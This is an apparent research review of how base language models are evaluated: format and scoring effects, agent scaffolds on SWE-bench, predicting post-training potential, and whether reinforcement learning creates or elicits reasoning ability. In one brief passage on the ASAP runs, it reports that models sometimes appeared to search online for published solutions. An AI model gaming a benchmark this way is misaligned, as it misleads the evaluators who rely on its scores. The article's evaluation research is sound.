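Base models can also outscore their instruction-tuned versions. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Without examples in the prompt, the base version of Kimi-K2 solved 98.9% and the tuned version 67.6%. With eight examples, the scores were 97.9% and 95.8%. Adding the examples also moved the tuned version of Qwen3-8B from 30 points behind its base model to 3 points ahead.

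The base and tuned models were sampled and marked differently, so these results don't show that instruction tuning damaged the models' arithmetic. The base models' 20 attempts each began with a different token, and a small language model then picked the answer out of whatever they wrote. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes 20 attempts nearly identical. They therefore had little more than one real chance, compared with roughly 20 for the base models, and were marked more strictly. Kimi-K2's recovery with eight examples also suggests it could do the arithmetic all along.

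On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base model won in six of the eight pairs when the models were given no examples. But part of that evidence looks faulty, because the base models SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

The choice of marking program alone can change the result. On 500 harder mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 with another. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found that one program treated two ways of typesetting ¼ as different answers.

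### Training ten vectors to fix the format

A more systematic remedy is to teach every model the required form while changing as little else as possible. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll et al., 2026) does this without altering the model's weights. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The method puts ten extra vectors in front of the question and trains only those, for 80 steps on about 640 examples from the benchmark's training set. These vectors act as a learned instruction. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they amount to about 0.0006% of its size.

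In a blog post of the same title, Erkan gives an example of the errors that this removes. A base model correctly worked out that a girl had 16 seashells, but it didn't put the number after the marker that the scoring program looks for. It then repeated the question and answered it with 8.

The training might also teach the subject, so the researchers tracked correctness and format separately on seven models and seven datasets. Correctness stayed flat while the share of answers in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%. This is good evidence that the training didn't teach the subject for multiple-choice questions, where they measured correctness from the probabilities of the options. The evidence is weaker for open questions, because a judge model gave credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in the response. A base model that gave several answers could get credit for one of them,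 which could inflate the score before tuning and hide a small gain in knowledge.

### A software task as a document to continue

Format errors matter far more in agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many turns. A model that writes a valid command 95% of the time gets through 30 turns without an error only about a fifth of the time. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Before They Can Solve* that base models solve almost no such tasks from start to finish, even with many attempts, because they can't operate the tools reliably.

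Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, got much higher scores by changing the format. Their method, ASAP, works with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real software projects. The model has to find the relevant code and change it, and the project's tests decide whether the change works. A program known as a scaffold runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. Ordinary scaffolds explain the tools in a system prompt and expect an assistant to reply in a fixed format. ASAP presents the whole run as a log for the base model to continue:

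1. Each turn of the log has a heading, some free-form thinking and a shell command between a pair of tags. The model writes one thought and one command, then generation stops. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the log between another pair of tags and lets the model continue.
2. The first three turns come from a run on the same task by an instruction-tuned model. They usually look around the project and may open relevant files. Every base model gets the same three turns for a given task.
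3. If the model submits its work before it has edited anything, the scaffold refuses once and adds a hint that at least one source file needs a change. If the model keeps repeating a command, the scaffold suggests trying something else. It gives each hint only once, and if the model makes the same mistake again, the run ends.

Qin and colleagues used the SWE-agent scaffold to run each of six base models eight times on every task. A run can end when the model submits or after 30 turns.

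| Base model | Solved at one attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Tasks solved in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 37.70% | 59.40% | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 34.23% | 56.20% | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 21.85% | 46.60% | 16 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 15.97% | 41.40% | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 7.38% | 24.20% | 0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base | 7.12% | 23.00% | 0 |

MiMo solves some tasks reliably and many others rarely or never. If every task were equally hard for it, a 37.7% chance of success per attempt would mean solving about 98% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, and probably none all eight times. Qwen3-30B more than triples its score when given eight attempts, but it doesn't solve any task every time.

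In the ordinary scaffold, the final version of MiMo-V2.5 solved 74.00% of the tasks, and the final version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 49.40%. Because the scaffolds differ, the gaps between the base and final versions do not measure the effect of post-training alone. The logs do show where the base models lose points. MiMo's base model ended about 35% of its runs without changing any code, compared with 1.6% for the final version. After a failed test, both base models made another valid edit only about 30% of the time, roughly half as often as their final versions.

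### How much help the base models get

Scores depend heavily on the format. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% with the log format and 4.33% when everything had to be in JSON, and MiMo fell from 42% to 14.67%. This largely explains why the results conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, whose ten base models include the same Qwen3.5-35B. A near-zero score in an ordinary scaffold mostly shows that the model can't use that scaffold. But ASAP's scores are also lower bounds, like any measured capability. Changing the scaffold from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B from 21.85% to 32.95%, while Qwen3-30B dropped to 4.00%.

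The opening turns are harder to justify because an assistant wrote them. They show the format, but they can also do some of the searching that the test is supposed to measure. Removing them lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score by 9 points, to 24% of the sample, and MiMo's by 14 points, to 28%, so both models kept most of their score without the assistant's help. Qin and colleagues stopped at three turns because longer prefixes sometimes gave away part of the solution. When another model wrote the opening turns, scores changed by at most 3 points and MiMo stayed ahead.

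The researchers report no run without the recovery hints, so the number of points the hints add is unknown. The hints contain nothing about the task itself, but a reminder to edit a file before submitting replaces a judgement that a competent agent should make for itself. Cheating is a smaller concern, since the model appeared to look for a published solution online in only 0.07% of the 24,000 runs.

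As a further check, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, without ASAP's help. (Fine-tuning every candidate in this way is also a method of comparison in its own right.)

| Model | Base model with ASAP | After identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% |
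| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns. With 24 possible orders, a match by luck is unlikely, but the bottom two models are so close that their order means little. The researchers treat the result only as a consistency check. The sizes of the gains are more informative. The two weak models gained about 12 points and the two strong ones about 3, which narrowed the gap between best and worst from 27 points to 19. Part of the original gap therefore came from differences in how well the models could act as agents before any fine-tuning, and light training removed that part.

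### Base models that have already practised

The strong models may have gained less because they had already seen similar data. Qin and colleagues could examine this in their own 30-billion-parameter model because they knew its training data. After general pretraining, they trained it on data that included questions, answers and instructions but no agent transcripts. During this stage, the model mostly learned to use the interface. By the end, it wrote valid commands 97% of the time, up from 80%, but solved only 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt.

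The next stage added agent transcripts, and the ASAP score rose to 27.30%. The share of runs that produced a usable code change went from 36% to 64%, while the share of valid commands stayed high, so better formatting can't explain the rise. In the last third of this stage, the ASAP score rose 4.35 points while the average of the team's conventional benchmarks moved by 0.09. Two later stages with more transcripts brought the ASAP score only to 30.65%.

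The jump can't be attributed to the transcripts alone, because the same stage lengthened the training context from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. A software run easily exceeds 8,000 tokens. The earlier checkpoint could read longer logs only through a mathematical adjustment to how it represents positions in the text, and it may have failed to use information from earlier in the run. Separating the two causes would take another training run with the longer context and no transcripts.

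Singhal and colleagues did a similar experiment at NVIDIA. They gave one base model 100 billion tokens of long-context mid-training, once with agent transcripts and once without, then applied identical fine-tuning. The model solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified with no mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training but no transcripts, and 63.5% with transcripts. Both mid-training runs used the same context length, so the 3-point difference between them comes from the data. Transcripts therefore likely mattered in the Tencent model too, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that model's 17-point rise they caused, because heavy fine-tuning gave every NVIDIA model practice as an agent before the test. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) also reports a gain, from 12.4% to 17.7% after post-training, for a model that had an agent-focused mid-training stage.

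Mid-training can replace much of post-training. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model solved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified after mid-training on agent transcripts, without supervised fine-tuning. Like NVIDIA's mid-trained models, it still counts as a base model.

Among the six models, Qwen3.5-35B scored 34.23%, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen3-30B scored 7.38%. The gap resembles the one between the Tencent model's checkpoints before and after the transcript stage. Newer transcript data could explain much of it, but so could better pretraining in general. ASAP measures what a base model can do before post-training, including anything it learned from transcripts. The Tencent model's score of 10.15% before the transcript stage is closer to what a model can do without transcript training, though that checkpoint had already trained on instructions.

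## Predicting from a base model how good the assistant will be

A developer may have several base models but the budget to turn only one into a full assistant. The model that scores best today may not gain the most from further training. The developer wants to know each model's *post-training potential*, meaning how good an assistant it would make. Post-training every candidate would answer this but is expensive, so researchers look for a measurement on the base models that ranks them in the same order as their future assistants.

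Ordinary benchmarks can be poor predictors of how good an assistant a base model will become. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak correlation between base models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the finished assistants' scores on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations. Testing base models on HealthBench directly would show little, because they are bad at writing long answers to medical questions. The paper instead proposes RuDE (rubric-based discriminative evaluation), which tests whether a base model can recognise a good answer before it has learned to write one.

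### How RuDE makes and scores a pair of answers

RuDE takes its questions from four benchmarks that come with rubrics, which are lists of things an answer should or shouldn't do. Li and colleagues sort these criteria into four groups, the "4C taxonomy":

- *Competence*: facts, logic and correct procedure
- *Content*: completeness, coherence and relevance
- *Control*: format, length, and required or forbidden elements
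- *Compliance*: safety, persona and practical usefulness

A RuDE score therefore deliberately mixes capability, instruction adherence and preference alignment, because a good assistant needs all of them.

For each question, Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 checks it against the whole rubric and sends back corrections until it passes. Gemini then writes another answer of about the same length that breaks between one and five chosen criteria and meets all the others. GPT-4.1 checks this too, and the researchers discard any answer that still fails after five rounds. They produced 28,683 pairs in medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. When they reviewed 100 pairs by hand, they agreed with 92% of the labels.

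They also tried two simpler methods. One was to take the best and worst of 32 answers from the same model, but GPT-5 picked the better of its own answers only 27% of the time. The other was to rewrite just the relevant passage of a good answer. This was too easy, probably because the edits were noticeable. Two base models of very different sizes scored 79% and 81%.

In one medical pair, a hospital pharmacist asks what dose of the antibiotic gentamicin to give an 85-year-old with a heart infection and weak kidneys. Both answers advise against gentamicin, recommend the same two other drugs and give a reduced dose in case gentamicin is unavoidable. Only one asks whether the pharmacist has checked that the bacteria aren't resistant. The other was written to fail this criterion. If the bacteria are highly resistant, gentamicin would expose the patient to its side effects without helping.

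The score of a base model θ on a set of n pairs is

S(θ) = (1/n) Σ 1[ℓ(y⁺ | x) > ℓ(y⁻ | x)]

Here x is the question, y⁺ the better answer, y⁻ the flawed one, and ℓ the log probability the model gives an answer. The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives the answer with the resistance question a log probability of −610 and the other −622. It gets the pair right, and the margin doesn't matter. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right scores 70%.

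The formula's rationale is that preference optimisation makes preferred answers more probable, so a base model that already assigns them a higher probability has less to learn.

Li and colleagues show the model two solved examples, then both answers, labelled A and B in random order, and the model has to pick a letter. This avoids comparing the log probabilities of whole answers, which are summed over hundreds of tokens and depend on many harmless choices of wording. Those choices could easily outweigh one missing question about resistance. But the model must be able to handle lettered options, and Gu and colleagues found that small models learn this late.

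That may have affected the results. Guessing would give about 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B scored between 39.5% and 43.4% in the four domains. With over a thousand pairs in each domain, those scores are too low to be bad luck. The model may sometimes have failed to give a valid letter, or it may have preferred the flawed answers because Gemini was told to state errors with complete confidence and never hedge. Only a preference for the flawed answers would show poor judgement of quality.

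### How well RuDE predicts the assistants

Li and colleagues tested 16 base models, ranging from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and compared their RuDE scores with the official assistants' scores on the original benchmarks. The intervals in the table are approximate and based on the number of models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Complex instructions | 0.91 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
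| PRBench | Law and finance | 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.67 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| WritingBench | Creative writing | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.85 |

The paper's abstract reports a correlation above 90%, but that holds only for AdvancedIF, a benchmark of instruction adherence. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, RuDE puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 86% of the time at a correlation of 0.91 and about 71% at 0.62, compared with 50% by chance. It would be right less often for two similar models.

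The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because eight of the 16 models are from the Qwen family and resemble one another.

Perplexity, the measure behind the published loss curves, did slightly better than RuDE on AdvancedIF, with a correlation of 0.93, but its correlation on HealthBench was only 0.04. RuDE's advantage is that it works at least moderately well in all four domains. It also needs little compute, since testing all 16 models took about 100 GPU-hours.

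These scores come from the easiest pairs, with three flaws in creative writing and five elsewhere. With a single flaw, as in the gentamicin example, the average model scored 53% on complex instructions and 50% or less in the other domains, which is about chance level. RuDE can identify base models that distinguish bad answers from good ones, but most of them fail to detect a single subtle omission.

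The breakdown into four groups is harder to use because two tables in the paper label the same scores differently. For example, GLM-4.5's 61.0% is its Competence score in one table and its Compliance score in the other.

### Whether size or post-training explains the correlation

Larger models tend to score higher on RuDE and make better assistants, so RuDE scores could merely reflect model size. Li and colleagues don't adjust for size, but in a rough check using their figures, the logarithm of a model's parameter count correlates with its RuDE score at 0.76 on AdvancedIF and 0.86 on HealthBench.

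If size were the only link between RuDE scores and assistant scores, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with size. On AdvancedIF that product can't exceed 0.76, so size doesn't fully explain the observed correlation of 0.91. Size could fully explain the 0.67 on HealthBench if its correlation with the assistants' scores were 0.78, a quite plausible value (0.86 × 0.78 = 0.67).

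The best evidence against using model size as a predictor comes from a small experiment. Li and colleagues trained three base models on HealthBench with reinforcement learning for 200 steps, using the same data, rewards and settings. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, and Qwen3-4B overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as their RuDE scores had predicted. However, three models can finish in only six orders, so a random guess would have a one-in-six chance of being right. Qwen3 is also newer than Qwen2.5, so ranking the 4B and 7B models by generation would have given the right order too.

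This experiment avoids another problem with the main results, which is that different companies post-trained the 16 assistants. Li and colleagues argue that RuDE predicted the assistants' scores despite these differences, so it must measure something basic about the base models. Their argument holds if the differences are random, because random differences would weaken the correlation. But a company that is good at pretraining is probably also good at post-training, which would strengthen the correlation. Giving all 16 base models identical post-training would settle the matter, but it would require the expensive training that RuDE is meant to avoid.

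Li and colleagues also accept that a model might recognise good answers without being able to write them, so they treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good assistant.

### Practice for the test

Some base models have been trained more than others on the kind of question a test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first released in July 2024). It differs from contamination, where the test questions leak into the training data. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, none of them from the test. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

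They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school word problems, and fitted this formula:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

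Then they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap on both tests shrank to half a point. The researchers also recreated the gap using only older models. Those fine-tuned on this material led the untreated ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead vanished once both groups received the same further training.

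Changing the question format shows what the newer models had learned. The table gives the percentage-point gap between newer and older models on MMLU and two other tests.

| Test | Completion format | Letter format | Letter format after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were better at choosing a letter but didn't know more for the same amount of computing. The evidence is strong for multiple-choice tests but weaker for GSM8K, where there is no second format to compare. Training on 600,000 problems could teach a weak model a good deal of mathematics, so giving every model the same training may have removed a real difference in ability as well as differences in preparation.

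Equal training also changed the comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in its pretraining, looked clearly better than Llama 2, and Pythia, which was trained on older collections of text, never did better than guessing. Afterward, all three followed about the same curve of accuracy against compute.

The same problem could affect RuDE, which presents base models with lettered options. Qwen3-4B may have beaten Qwen2.5-7B partly because it had been trained more on this format, although its faster progress in reinforcement learning suggests that any such training was useful.

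### Training every model before comparing them

Giving models equal practice before testing them can also be a general method for choosing a base model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 examples from the training set, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and then ran the test.

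Different benchmarks ranked the models much more similarly after training. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55, no better than for tests of different subjects, to 0.84.

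Zhang and colleagues' choice of benchmarks may have helped their results slightly, because they left out five on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning. But they also left out one whose original ranking contradicted nearly all the others, which made ordinary testing look better.

After training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before, and models pretrained with more computing scored higher on it. Much of what the method finds may therefore be the effect of scale, so a developer who already knows how much computing went into each candidate may learn less from the method than the neat rankings suggest. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and whether the pattern holds for larger ones is unclear.

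The method requires many training runs, at least 4,392 for 61 models, 24 benchmarks and three learning rates. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer would need fewer benchmarks, since the rankings are similar from one to another. However, many newer benchmarks have no training set, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of a training set, and the rankings on two mathematics tests then agree to a similar degree.

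Perplexity may predict how base models will rank on benchmarks, with less compute than fine-tuning them first. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity before any fine-tuning, on text from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. The resulting ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average τ of 0.78, about as well as the benchmarks agreed with one another. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to raise test scores while making general text harder to predict.

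The two studies predict different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with perplexity's correlation of 0.04 on HealthBench. Zhang and colleagues predict scores on tests with mostly fixed answers, after each model has been trained for that test. Li and colleagues predict the quality of long, open-ended answers from assistants that different companies trained in their own ways. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their rankings of trained models would pick the best assistant, and high agreement between those rankings doesn't show that they would.

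Low perplexity can also be a misleading sign of how well a model will respond to further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from different stages of three models' pretraining and found that longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune.

A developer could instead begin post-training on every candidate, stop early and extrapolate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) scored such forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than assuming the last measured value will stay the same. LC-PFN, a method that extends a learning curve from its early part, scored 0.62 on pretraining and fine-tuning runs but only 0.13 on reinforcement learning. A simple power-law fit scored 0.44 and 0.04. Early results from reinforcement learning, now a major part of post-training, are therefore a poor guide to which candidate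 will finish ahead.

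## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings it out

Tests of base models would be most useful if post-training only brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Pachocki's argument for log-perplexity depends on this being true, and Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tests base models partly because post-training "tends to sharpen skills that a model already has". Whether this holds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is disputed, because the model learns only from its own attempts and it is unclear where a new ability would come from.

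*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions by giving both hundreds of attempts at the same problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them with many. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability and can remove some.

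### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k for a problem, evaluators sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A shortcut that uses the 20% success rate directly, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 49% and is too low on average. The benchmark score is the mean pass@k over all problems.

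Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.1. It scores 10% with one attempt per problem (k = 1) and 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, with 32 attempts (k = 32). After reinforcement learning, the model solves six of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four. It scores 54% at k = 1 and 60% at k = 32. The base model scores higher from k = 9 onward. The trained model is better for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve four problems that the base model sometimes solved.

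### The original experiments

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions trained using GRPO. In this common algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The largest k was 128 on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest.

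The base models overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Coding problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar curves. The starting models in those tests were already instruction-tuned or distilled, however, so the results compare two stages of post-training.

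The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several points. The table gives its percentage scores on MATH500 and on 821 new problems from Omni-MATH, which was also the source of the training problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
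| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Longer training kept raising the score for one attempt while lowering the score for 256 attempts. But the paper's claim that base models score higher than trained ones on every benchmark at large k is too strong. In its comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three matched or slightly beat it on the new Omni-MATH problems.

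Models solve mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME24, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

Distillation gave a different result. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. Pass@k can therefore detect added ability, at least when that ability comes from a stronger model.

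### Lucky guesses

A large k also makes it easier to score by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given answer at least once. Base models give more varied answers than models trained with reinforcement learning, so they may benefit more from guessing.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from guessing by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Among the school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

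Some of the valid solutions still involved luck. In one of the two AIME24 solutions that the paper prints as correct, the model has to find how many residents of a town own all four of a set of items. It sets up the right equation, but adds the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and later writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer of 73. The base model could evidently find the method, but the solution is weak evidence that it could carry it out.

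### Longer training and new combinations

One reply is that ordinary training runs stop too early. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in five subjects. To keep its answers varied, they sampled at a high temperature and penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which they periodically replaced with a newer one. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. These results show that long training can keep helping, but the report gives no scores for large k, so they don't contradict Yue and colleagues.

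Experiments on combining skills are a better test. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that change strings of text, so that no pretraining data could contain the answers. A model first learned single functions f and g by next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning on combined problems then taught it to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also transferred to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Neither next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions produced these results.

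Yuan and colleagues also object that base models catch up at large k only on tasks where their pass@k is already decent. The MATH500 results support this objection, because training can add less than four points when a base model already solves 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts. On Omni-MATH, however, reinforcement learning had plenty of room to improve the score and still added almost nothing.

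*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this ceiling. It used a small model pretrained only on chains of simple symbol rewrites, and the researchers knew all of the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning then enabled the model to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with many more attempts.

For a model to learn to combine skills, its training problems have to require combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while training on single skills helps only weakly with combined tasks. Even after learning to merge skills, the coding models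 in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new kind of solution.

Large gains can also occur without any new skill. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. Some problems required finding the result from a starting number, which suits working forwards, and others required finding the starting number from the result, which suits working backwards. A model that had learned both methods chose between them at random until reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, which raised its accuracy on harder problems to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and none discovered the other method.

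### Defining elicitation and creation

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers and penalises distance from the base model. The best possible result of such training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

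Here p₀ is the base model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, q is the trained model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Z scales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose correct answers together have a probability of 0.1% in the base model, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.2, their probability rises to 13%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 96%. Success can therefore appear quite suddenly, although the base model could already produce every one of these answers. If their original probability were exactly zero, it would stay zero. (Yue and colleagues trained their own models without the penalty, so the formula is only a rough guide to those runs.)

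A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. *Capability elicitation* makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and *capability creation* adds behaviours from outside it.

The training method alone doesn't determine whether training added an ability or only brought it out. Supervised fine-tuning can add an ability if the examples come from a stronger model, as in the distillation result. Reinforcement learning can also add one if search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps help the model complete a sequence that it would almost never complete by ordinary sampling.

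Whether a gain counts as creation or elicitation depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and is almost certain to within 10,000. Training that makes the solution reliable would count as creation with a budget of 100 attempts and as elicitation with a budget of 10,000. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no unique estimator. Their definitions are still useful, because under them anyone who claims a new capability must say how hard they searched for it in the base model.

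### What the base model can already do

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities has no general answer, because it depends on the state of the base model. Qu describes that state with two measurements:

- *Full-solution support* is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable k.
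- *Primitive coverage* is how reliably it carries out each single step when the prompt specifies the step. The score is the success rate on the weakest one.

If a base model knows the individual steps and often completes a solution within k attempts, reinforcement learning should mainly make the solutions it can already produce more likely, raising pass@1 more than pass@k. If the model knows the steps but almost never completes a solution, it needs help combining them, and if it lacks a step, it needs other training before reinforcement learning.

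Qu tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Operation F moves the first of five digits to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 41725 gives 17254, and applying G to that gives 47254. Each test problem used both operations in a sequence of two to four steps. Qu gave copies of each model different supervised training, then trained every copy with the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems.

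| Supervised training | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

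The model that had learned F and G carried out each almost perfectly, but reinforcement learning did not improve it on the combined task because it had no complete successes to reward. A hundred combined examples were enough to produce occasional successes, which reinforcement learning then made common. In the rows that start with low but nonzero scores, pass@64 rose by 30 points or more. Yue and colleagues saw no comparable gain at large k.

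Gemma-3-1B was apparently not an exception, although its test results made it look like one. After learning F and G separately, it solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu then found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning. If that means about six successes in 128,000 attempts, the same rate would give fewer than one success, on average, in the 9,600 attempts on the test problems. The model may therefore have had a small chance of solving the test problems despite scoring zero, and that chance was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work.

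The results support the first measurement better than the second. The model that learned G only from 300 combined examples still improved, even though it failed at G alone. Qu accepts that primitive coverage may not add any predictive power. Learning G beforehand did help at the supervised stage, where 100 combined examples produced some successes only in the models that had already learned both operations.

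*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that some initial success matters. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised practice with combinations brought a model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50% with half the training budget. According to Qu, the models of Yuan and colleagues must have got some combinations right by chance early in training.

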